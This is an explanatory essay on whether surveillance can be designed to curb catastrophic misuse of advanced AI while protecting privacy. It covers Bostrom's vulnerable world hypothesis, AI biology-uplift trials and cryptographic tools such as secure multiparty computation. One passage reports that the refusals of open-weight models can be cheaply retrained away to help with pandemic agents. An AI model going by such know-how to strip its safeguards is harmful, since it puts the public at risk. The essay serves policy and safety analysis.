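# Can surveillance be made benign and acceptable as a way to stabilise a world with advanced AI?

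## What is being proposed, and what "benign" would have to mean

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people, organisations, materials or machines to detect or influence what they do. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think the world will need more of it. They expect advanced AI to put means of mass destruction within reach of small groups and to push rival states and companies into a race, and they think better surveillance would help with both problems. They hope engineers and lawmakers can design it to expose serious threats while protecting everybody else's privacy and giving the watchers little power to abuse. Critics doubt that any such system would stay benign, and some think it would damage a free society even if it did.

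Ben Garfinkel (2018), in a talk at an effective altruism conference, explained the hope with the example of a bag that may hold a bomb. A police officer can open the bag to check, but she also sees everything else inside, some of it perhaps very personal. If she leaves it shut, she respects the owner's privacy but learns nothing. With a sniffer dog, she can open the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is never wrong, she learns whether there is a bomb and nothing more. Each false bark exposes the contents of a harmless bag, so a more accurate dog is better for both privacy and safety.

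Garfinkel also noted that using a dog makes the officer's conduct easier to check. The bag's owner can tell that the officer used a dog and did not rummage, and anyone within earshot knows whether it barked, so the officer would find it hard to invent an alarm. The dog in his example is idealised, and looking for explosives in a bag is much easier than looking for dangerous plans in a population. But the example still shows that the amount of privacy lost for a given gain in security depends on the tool used.

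### Three relations between watcher and watched

An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines surveillance more narrowly, as the systematic monitoring of human activity for social protection or control. This definition leaves out much monitoring that few people mind. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) points out that surveillance plays an important role in fire safety, biosafety, nuclear safety and aviation safety. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, an effort that includes surveillance to detect and respond to fires. A smoke alarm, for example, monitors a room continuously but reports only smoke.

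Debates about surveillance that affects people and organisations often conflate three relationships that differ in who holds power over whom.

A state that watches its residents can also fine, imprison or deport them, and they cannot opt out. As a mild example, Garfinkel described how some Chinese provinces use facial recognition cameras to identify jaywalkers and fine them automatically.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet abuses seemed to him surprisingly rare. He asked why such companies appear to do so much less harm, though he did not offer them as a model, and noted as one difference that Apple has no power of life and death over him. His impression rests on harms that outsiders can see, so it is better evidence about companies than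 about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which he put in the same group.

Two rival governments, or two rival AI developers, may want to watch each other to check that both are keeping an agreement. The watched party can refuse, and it mostly fears exposing secrets such as the details of weapons systems and the intellectual property in private laboratories, both of which Garfinkel mentioned. Neither side can arrest the other, and any abuse takes the form of spying under cover of inspection.

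These relations need separate treatment, but in practice data moves between them. US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a company's inability to arrest anyone is less reassuring if the police are among its customers. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) quotes Don Bell, a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, who compares such purchases to a police officer paying your landlord to get into your apartment. James Ball's *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) describes how little purchased data it can take to identify someone, since using an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service ties that account to a real name and perhaps a home address.

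### Two jobs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) named two weaknesses of the present world order that correspond to the two jobs for surveillance. He hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

One weakness is that states have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a prohibited act before anyone carries it out. No state can make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Surveillance would be used to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to make a pathogen with the help of an AI system.

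The other weakness is that states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security is at stake. Suppose two AI developers would both prefer a slower and safer pace, but each would be worst off if it slowed down alone. Promises help little if neither can see what the other is doing. If each can detect cheating early enough to respond, restraint is no longer a gamble, and cheating gains little. So the second job of surveillance is to make agreements between competitors safe to keep. People in arms control call this verification. It is only part of what Bostrom means by global governance, because an inspector can report a breach but cannot punish it or make anyone sign an agreement.

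Proponents use "stabilise" to mean preventing misuse and verifying agreements well enough that catastrophic misuse becomes unlikely and agreements hold. Preventing misuse requires finding a handful of people, before they act, among millions who look much like them. Verifying an agreement requires watching only a few large, known parties, and the verifier can miss small violations as long as it catches any that would give the cheater a decisive lead before they do so. Success at verification is therefore weak evidence that mass screening would work, and the failures of mass screening are weak evidence against verification.

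The same job can also involve more than one pair of watcher and watched. A government that promises a rival to limit the training of AI models will have to watch its own companies to keep its word. An AI company that checks its users' requests for signs of weapon-making is doing preventive work that the police would otherwise have to attempt with less information.

### What AI changes

Agencies have long stored far more data than they could pay people to examine. Lawyers call the resulting protection practical obscurity, meaning that anyone can look up a record but doing so takes so much work that hardly anyone does. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, argues that AI is ending it. His main example, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* (2026), is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US office to which banks must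 report suspicious transactions. It receives about four million reports a year, and by his rough estimate nobody reads 99.99 per cent of them. McKenzie thinks Americans have tolerated the database because the government, when it set the system up, could manage only about a hundred complex prosecutions a year and would naturally use them against drug traffickers and terrorists. With a language model, an agency could process every report. It could also ask for everything about one named man and work out from his large donations where he goes to church.

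The cost of reading is probably only part of the explanation. At ten minutes a report, four million reports would occupy about 330 full-time analysts, and a determined government could have hired them long ago. Cheap analysis makes a bigger difference for material that no staff could ever have been large enough to review, such as recorded speech, intercepted messages in many languages or camera footage. McKenzie's other examples are of this kind. A journalist obtained transcripts of every episode of Hillary Clinton's podcast for less than a dollar. Agencies could once use only as much foreign-language material as their translators could handle, but a model can now do a first pass over everything and leave perhaps the most interesting 0.1 per cent to a human. Investigators who once searched documents for incriminating keywords can now have a model flag passages that show guilty intent in words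 no one thought to search for.

McKenzie also stresses that friction limits searching. To get a warrant, an officer has to write down reasons and find a judge to sign. When a search takes a few keystrokes, officers search more. An article that McKenzie puts at about twenty years old, in a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement magazine, said the agency's agents searched the financial database roughly a million times a year. If that is right, easy searching had weakened this limit well before language models existed, and AI extends an older trend.

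However, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney think AI makes surveillance different in kind. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) they write that computers have long tracked where people go and whom they contact, and that AI can also examine what people say and answer complicated questions about what they do. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI on vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. The campaign group thinks these tools can probably map relationships, track and predict movements, and pick out targets.

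Garfinkel's case for optimism depends on another use of the same automation. Like the dog, software can make the first judgement about a set of data, so that no human has to look at the part it passes over. It can also remove sensitive details before anyone sees them, for example by blurring faces in footage from police body cameras. Garfinkel expected auditors to find software easier to supervise than people, since they can inspect its code, rely on its logs and measure its error rate. There are hardly any error statistics for an individual officer's hunches. Software also has no personal motive to misuse the data, whereas Garfinkel recalled that NSA staff had looked up their partners and former partners often enough to coin a word for it, "LoveInt".

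The person who types the query may have some, though, which limits the argument. Software protects privacy only to the extent that its operators cannot get more from it than the agreed answer. Garfinkel was also speaking in 2018, and auditors cannot read a large language model line by line as they might read an ordinary program. He granted that AI is often a black box but replied that the human brain is even more opaque. That is true, but it helps less when one model makes the same hidden mistake in millions of cases. He put more weight on cryptographic methods, which let an investigator get an agreed result from data without collecting the data in readable form.

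### Tests for "benign" and "attractive"

To be benign, a surveillance system would have to meet four conditions. It must detect what it is meant to detect, since otherwise the intrusion has no benefit. It must reveal little else. It must resist abuse, both by the people who run it now and by those who may inherit it. An officer who retrained a sniffer dog to bark at banned books, for example, would change what it searches for without passers-by noticing. Finally, people must go on meeting, arguing and trying out unpopular ideas much as before. A system could meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, because people who cannot check what the system reveals about them may hold back anyway.

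Nielsen's 2023 notes contain a demanding version of this standard, called "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a regime would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people enjoy today, including many types of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he meant very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and practical elsewhere. In the later essay he added that the protection should come from the design, ideally enforced by technical means or the laws of nature, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build such a system.

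His comparison with today's liberties is difficult because people already live with data brokers, cameras and bulk collection. A more discreet system would be an improvement if it replaced these, but if governments added it to what they have, people would be under more surveillance than before, however well the new system worked. Proposals for benign surveillance seldom specify whether the new system would replace existing surveillance or add to it.

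The conditions can also conflict. A more sensitive alarm detects more bombs but also leads to more searches of harmless bags. Garfinkel described another conflict, over the rules officials use to choose whom to search. The public needs to know these rules to judge whether they are fair and accurate, but officials often reply that publishing them would teach the guilty how to avoid being searched. Letting everyone inspect a system can therefore make it harder to abuse but easier to evade.

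Separately, a system is "attractive" if people and states would accept it knowing how it works. That knowledge is essential, because millions of people accept their phones' terms without knowing what the phones collect, and a frightened public may accept almost anything for a while. Garfinkel thought that even someone who cared nothing for privacy should care about acceptance. A proposal to put government cameras in every home would fail because other people would refuse, whatever it did for security. The condition is stricter between states, because a government can decline to sign an agreement if it expects inspectors to take its secrets.

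### The main positions

Bostrom argues that if a discovery put mass destruction within easy reach of individuals, civilisation would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance to cope reliably, though he leaves open whether such a discovery is possible. Garfinkel and Nielsen put their hopes in limited disclosure, through systems that reveal an agreed answer and conceal the rest. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, fears that one person's share of humanity's resources may some day be enough to destroy the world, and would rather surveil things than people. Supporters of mutual visibility, such as David Brin in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, would let people under surveillance watch those who surveil them. Others reject the project. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) argues that the mass surveillance that followed the attacks of 11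 September 2001 has grown far beyond its original justification.

A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone might want inspectors in every large data centre but no new powers to read anyone's messages.

### The setting in late 2026

Section 702, the US law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, lapsed in June 2026, though the NSA may keep using it until March 2027. According to Mother Jones, the Trump administration wants the outgoing Congress to renew it, while 80 civil rights groups are asking the next Congress for tighter limits on surveillance generally. In the November elections, voters in several cities chose to remove Flock roadside cameras or to require public approval for them. Arrangements between the rival powers are less developed so far. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue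 amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a planned channel through which each would alert the other to serious AI incidents, which depends on each side's willingness to report. According to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

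## The argument that dangerous technologies would make pervasive surveillance necessary

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than especially wise technology policy.

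Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. It requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists learned this only by doing the research. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. Shutting one country's physics departments would not have stopped scientists elsewhere from making the same discovery, and people would have hidden some glass and batteries if a government had tried to confiscate them. He thinks extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

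For weapons that individuals could use, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technological development continues, people may discover a means of mass destruction that is easy for individuals or small groups to use.
2. Some people would use it even at the cost of their own lives, so the threat of punishment would not stop everyone.
3. Halting research, changing people's motives, and withholding knowledge or materials would not reliably stop them either.
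4. Civilisation could therefore count on surviving such a discovery only if states could notice preparations for an attack and intervene in time, everywhere in the world.

The vulnerable world hypothesis goes further than the first premise because it holds that such capabilities will eventually arrive. Bostrom argues that civilisation is exposed to them while it remains in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. Two are the weaknesses in preventive policing and global governance described earlier. The third is a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. By "devastation", the hypothesis means the death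 of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts longer than a decade.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would get worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

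### Why the conclusion has two parts

Some black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted destruction for its own sake. In a scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", new technology lets a nuclear power destroy its rival's weapons before the rival can respond, perhaps because submarines have become easy to track. Each side then has a reason to attack first, for fear that the other will. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and billions of people ruin it through ordinary activities that each do little harm. He also considers accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

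Bostrom's answer to the lone attacker is preventive policing, but that does not stop a government from launching missiles, so he also calls for strong global governance. Better surveillance at home could even make war between states worse. He points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

Some dangers would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its residents would endanger everyone else, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. The requirement that surveillance be worldwide is therefore a demanding part of his conclusion, because a country with a very careful surveillance system of its own could still be exposed to dangers from its neighbours.

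### Why he thinks other remedies fall short

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. Bostrom regards that as unrealistic, and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it could be done. He does favour differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making nuclear bombs easier to build. But if attack still has the advantage over defence once both are fully developed, this policy only delays the danger.

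Bostrom argues against relying on changed motives, suggesting that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a given technology would need for civilisation to collapse. The number could be one, hundreds or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance of the required number falling in that gap is 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and 5 per cent if it spans six.

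Censorship fails in the long run because other people can rediscover a secret. Controls on materials work well when an essential ingredient is scarce, as with nuclear weapons, but fail when the ingredients are already in every home. Each of these measures might stop a particular weapon, but Bostrom objects that none gives general protection against whatever dangerous technologies may be invented. Much of his conclusion depends on wanting protection that general.

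### The "freedom tag" and its cost

To illustrate very intensive surveillance, Bostrom imagines that everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, as most buildings and vehicles do.

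The imagined system has some safeguards. It blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until officers need them for an investigation. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised feed, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of those citizens want an investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

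He estimates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a level the price might fall to, and he does not break it down into devices and staff. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total comes to about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates and about 0.8 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries, so he appears to use the adjusted measure.

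At $14 an hour, a budget of $140 per wearer per year would pay for only ten hours of an officer's time, even if the device, data links and storage were free. A year has 8,760 hours, so the budget is plausible only if software is accurate enough to dismiss about 99.9 per cent of the footage without anyone seeing it.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime. But that saving depends on the police using the tags against ordinary crime, a much wider purpose than preventing the end of civilisation.

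### What Bostrom does and does not advocate

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it provides a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not claim that it outweighs all the reasons against them. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell's report on a talk he gave, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and acknowledging "massive risks".

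The paper describes several of these risks. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on people whom anonymity now protects. People who believed that everything they said was on the record might become guarded and bland. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

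Even so, readers who took the paper as a recommendation had some grounds for it. Its summary for policymakers explicitly states the need for worldwide surveillance. It then says that narrower measures, such as vetting and monitoring staff in some biology laboratories, can protect against a limited set of dangerous inventions. Someone who mainly fears a few dangers that experts can already name could accept most of Bostrom's reasoning and ask only for those measures.

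### Nielsen's version for AI

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking such a system to design and help release a pandemic virus. Developers would reply that they will align their systems, meaning train them to behave as intended, so that the systems refuse such requests.

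Nielsen doubts that refusals will work for long. National militaries are unlikely to accept a system that withholds knowledge from them, and many open-source groups will not want one either. People can also remove the refusals from a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that he could retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents for a few hundred dollars.

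This argument rests on a more general claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual-use. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have had the benefits without the danger. If an AI system's understanding of biology is deep enough to produce great cures, it will also be very close to the knowledge needed to cause great harm. Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems are inherently easier to build, because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, whereas guardrails require people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

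He concludes that making individual systems obedient does not make the world safe, because safety depends on how much destructive power the systems confer, whoever controls them. Companies pay for alignment work because it makes their products more attractive, but the market undersupplies protection outside the model, such as controls on equipment for making genetic material, defensive technology and better institutions. He even says that much alignment work increases the danger by speeding up the arrival of ASI.

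The point about removable guardrails applies most directly to open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep refusing dangerous requests, which helps as long as no open model is equally capable. Nielsen's argument also does not lead directly to surveillance. When he asks what people should do instead, he says he wishes he knew, then favours work that strengthens governance and defence outside the AI companies. The provably beneficial surveillance described in his 2023 notes is one of several options.

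### Whether such a weapon exists, and who would use it

Nobody knows of a technology that would count as a black ball. In his earlier notes, Nielsen used the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that civilisation is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He believed something like this for most of his life.

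One argument for the friendly view is that if a simple process could wreck the planet, it would have happened naturally by now. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while someone who understands the subject can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and widespread sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they had learned enough chemistry, any one of them could start one that burned the whole surface. The example shows that a civilisation could be in great danger without suspecting it, but it isn't evidence that ours is.

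Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. Many terrorists have political aims that a global catastrophe would ruin, and the people who do want an apocalypse are often mentally ill and disorganised. Nielsen accepts that most such people have not been very competent, but his main counterexample is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. He cites the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. By Nielsen's account, the cult's attacks killed dozens.

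Aum is evidence for both sides. It was a wealthy, organised group with apocalyptic aims, but it worked for years on chemical and biological weapons and fell far short of what it wanted. If such groups mainly lack competence, the argument for surveillance depends heavily on whether AI can supply it.

### Whether AI already lowers the barrier

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a type researchers use to deliver genes. The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,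 with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. On cell culture alone, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell culture success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant.

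The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect on the main measure. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about thirteen for a statistically significant result. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. It also gave everyone a working laboratory, so it did not test how hard it is to obtain equipment and materials in secret. About one novice in fifteen completed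 the core tasks without AI, so those tasks were already less of a barrier than one might have supposed.

The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including virology questions and programming tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks, most of whom did one task each. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials on novices could miss the people AI helps most.

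Developers run their own tests before releasing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial meant to measure how much risk releasing its new model, Beam, would add to the existing risk. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using Beam and others using Kimi K3, which was already available. Reflection reports that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. It says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. Measuring added risk is reasonable for one company, but if each developer compares its model only with the last one, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

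These studies measure how much AI helps people with difficult procedures that specialists already know, which is far from testing for a black ball. So far, the help has been considerable in written tests but modest in laboratory work. The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026, so its result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Whether defences would be enough

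In the EA Forum discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one participant argues that mass surveillance is not necessary even if a single person could start a pandemic that would kill billions, because very good vaccines, protective equipment or improvements to the immune system would also be enough. This seriously weakens the claim that surveillance is necessary, since one adequate defence against a weapon removes the need to watch everybody for signs of it. Bostrom's framework allows for this, as he says that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable.

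Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to his own argument is a broader version of this one. Societies have usually let innovation proceed and dealt with problems as they appeared, as when the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, but he worries that capabilities may later improve faster than institutions can adapt, and that there may not be a defence against every attack. Simple offensive technologies can be very hard to defend against, as nuclear weapons have shown.

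However, nuclear weapons also suggest that restricting access to materials can be effective without pervasive surveillance. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said he knew of a method of building a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Decades later, no terrorist group is known to have built one, and Nielsen suggests that this may be because fissile material is so hard to get. Governments have restricted access to it without monitoring everyone who understands physics.

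### Mapping the dangers and studying the attackers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that Bostrom takes his metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn too literally. Researchers do not invent things at random, and each technology builds on others, so he proposes that they map the possible paths of development and identify the dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail because he knows what each group of parts does. He answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by saying that experts have often declared things impossible that soon became routine, and he quotes Orville Wright's claim that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris.

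Nielsen's examples can also be used against him. One of the inventors of the aeroplane could not foresee what aeroplanes would do, so a map of technologies that nobody has invented yet is likely to contain large errors. A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen notes that after Taylor discussed crude bombs in a book, a physicist worked out a design for one himself. Mapping therefore seems more useful for deciding which research to slow down or watch than as a replacement for other protection.

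Ćirković also wants researchers to study who joins the apocalyptic residual and why. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these people. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. He presents both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework.

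A novel is weak evidence for the size of such an effect, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy. If, as Bostrom calculates, halving the number of willing attackers would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount.

### Whether to build the system in advance

Although all this is uncertain, Bostrom warns that if states wait for a clear threat before building anything, there may not be time. A system like the freedom tag would take many years to make reliable, whereas a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. He suggests that states could build the capacity beforehand and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, but thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

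This argument is hard to limit because it requires very little evidence of danger. If a threat might appear within days, standing surveillance could be justified at any time, even when no known technology is close to being that dangerous. The argument also assumes that the standby system is fairly safe, but a government could switch it on for other reasons long before any black ball appeared. Bostrom's own practical advice is more modest. He would start with the fields where black balls seem most likely, by tracking key biological materials and equipment better, monitoring scientists in laboratories more closely, and vetting biotechnology suppliers' customers more strictly.

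## Systems that report serious threats and conceal everything else

Bostrom's freedom tag would record nearly everything its wearer did, so the wearer's privacy would depend on rules about who could view the recording. Other writers hope to build systems that never give the watchers more information than they need, and argue that a gain in security does not have to bring an equal loss of privacy.

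Garfinkel complained that people usually either debate how much privacy to give up for a given amount of security or deny that they must give up any, a claim he found implausible. He wanted more work on making the trade-off less severe over the next 10 or 20 years.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for such systems. Structured transparency, a name suggested by the technologist Eric Drexler, means designing the flow of information so that a watcher can learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing more. A system has it to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the totals without learning how anyone else voted.

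Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. First, anyone who receives a copy of some data can usually do what they like with it. Second, useful facts come bundled with others. A driving licence shows a doorman the holder's name and address as well as her age, and she can't cut out only her date of birth, because he would have no reason to trust the scrap. Third, an overseer who checks for misuse normally has to see the data, and could then misuse it too. The researchers think digital tools can largely deal with the bundling and oversight problems, but that nobody will ever fully solve the copying problem.

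They divide the task into five parts:

- Input privacy means that whoever processes the data cannot read it, as a postal worker cannot read a sealed letter.
- Output privacy means that whoever receives the answer cannot work backwards from it to other facts about the people in the data.
- Input verification shows that the data came from the claimed source, as a signature does.
- Output verification shows that the agreed calculation, and no other, produced the answer.
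- Flow governance settles who can change the rules, as when a deposit box needs several keys.

Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance sets a higher standard by requiring the whole system to be good for people as well as precise. Mathematical proofs could cover only some of the system, since they do not apply to its real-world parts, such as buildings and officials.

Nielsen thinks nobody yet knows how to build such a system, but he is hopeful, partly because so few people have tried. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives. He points to the messaging app Signal to show what designers can do when they put users first. In 2026 he also listed encrypted screening of DNA orders and zero-knowledge methods for nuclear inspections among the promising ideas. The lack of past attempts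 is a good reason to do research, but it doesn't show that a working system is possible.

### The cryptographic tools

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals have seen 5, 9 and 4 cases of an infection and want only the total. Each splits its count into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Say the first hospital splits 5 into 12, −10 and 3, the second splits 9 into −4, 6 and 7, and the third splits 4 into 1, 8 and −5. Each hospital adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The first gets 12 − 4 + 1 = 9, the second gets 4 and the third gets 5. These add up to 18, the correct total.

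No hospital has seen another's count, but two of them could find the third's by pooling their counts and subtracting them from 18. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts. Real systems use the same kind of splitting for far more complicated calculations. Garfinkel cited a 2015 design for detecting value-added tax fraud. It keeps companies' records private and reveals only the mismatches between one company's purchases and another's sales. He believed the Estonian government had used it.

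Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) discusses how a government's financial intelligence unit could check a list of suspects against a bank's customers without telling the bank whom it suspects or obtaining the bank's full customer list. One solution turns the list of suspects into a polynomial, a formula that equals zero only for people on the list.

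If the suspects are numbers 3 and 7, the formula is (x − 3)(x − 7), or x² − 10x + 21. The unit encrypts the numbers 1, −10 and 21 and sends them to the bank. For customer 7 the bank calculates 49 − 70 + 21 = 0, and for customer 5 it calculates 25 − 50 + 21 = −4, without being able to read either result. The bank then multiplies each result by a random number and sends the products back. The unit decrypts a zero for a match and a meaningless number for any other customer. This requires only adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by known ones. The Paillier system, described in OpenMined's *Private set intersection with the Paillier cryptosystem*, can do both. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation but is much slower. In the European Union, financial intelligence units have used a privacy-preserving matching system, FIU.net, for more than a decade.

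A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. With a digital version, the woman at the door could prove to the doorman that she is over 18, on the authority of the office that issued her licence, without revealing her birthday, name or address.

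Another approach is secure hardware, which hides the data from whoever owns or operates the computer. A processor decrypts the data only inside a sealed area of the chip, runs a program there, and signs a statement identifying the program. The calculation is fast because it runs on decrypted data. But users have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

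### Finding one phone near three banks

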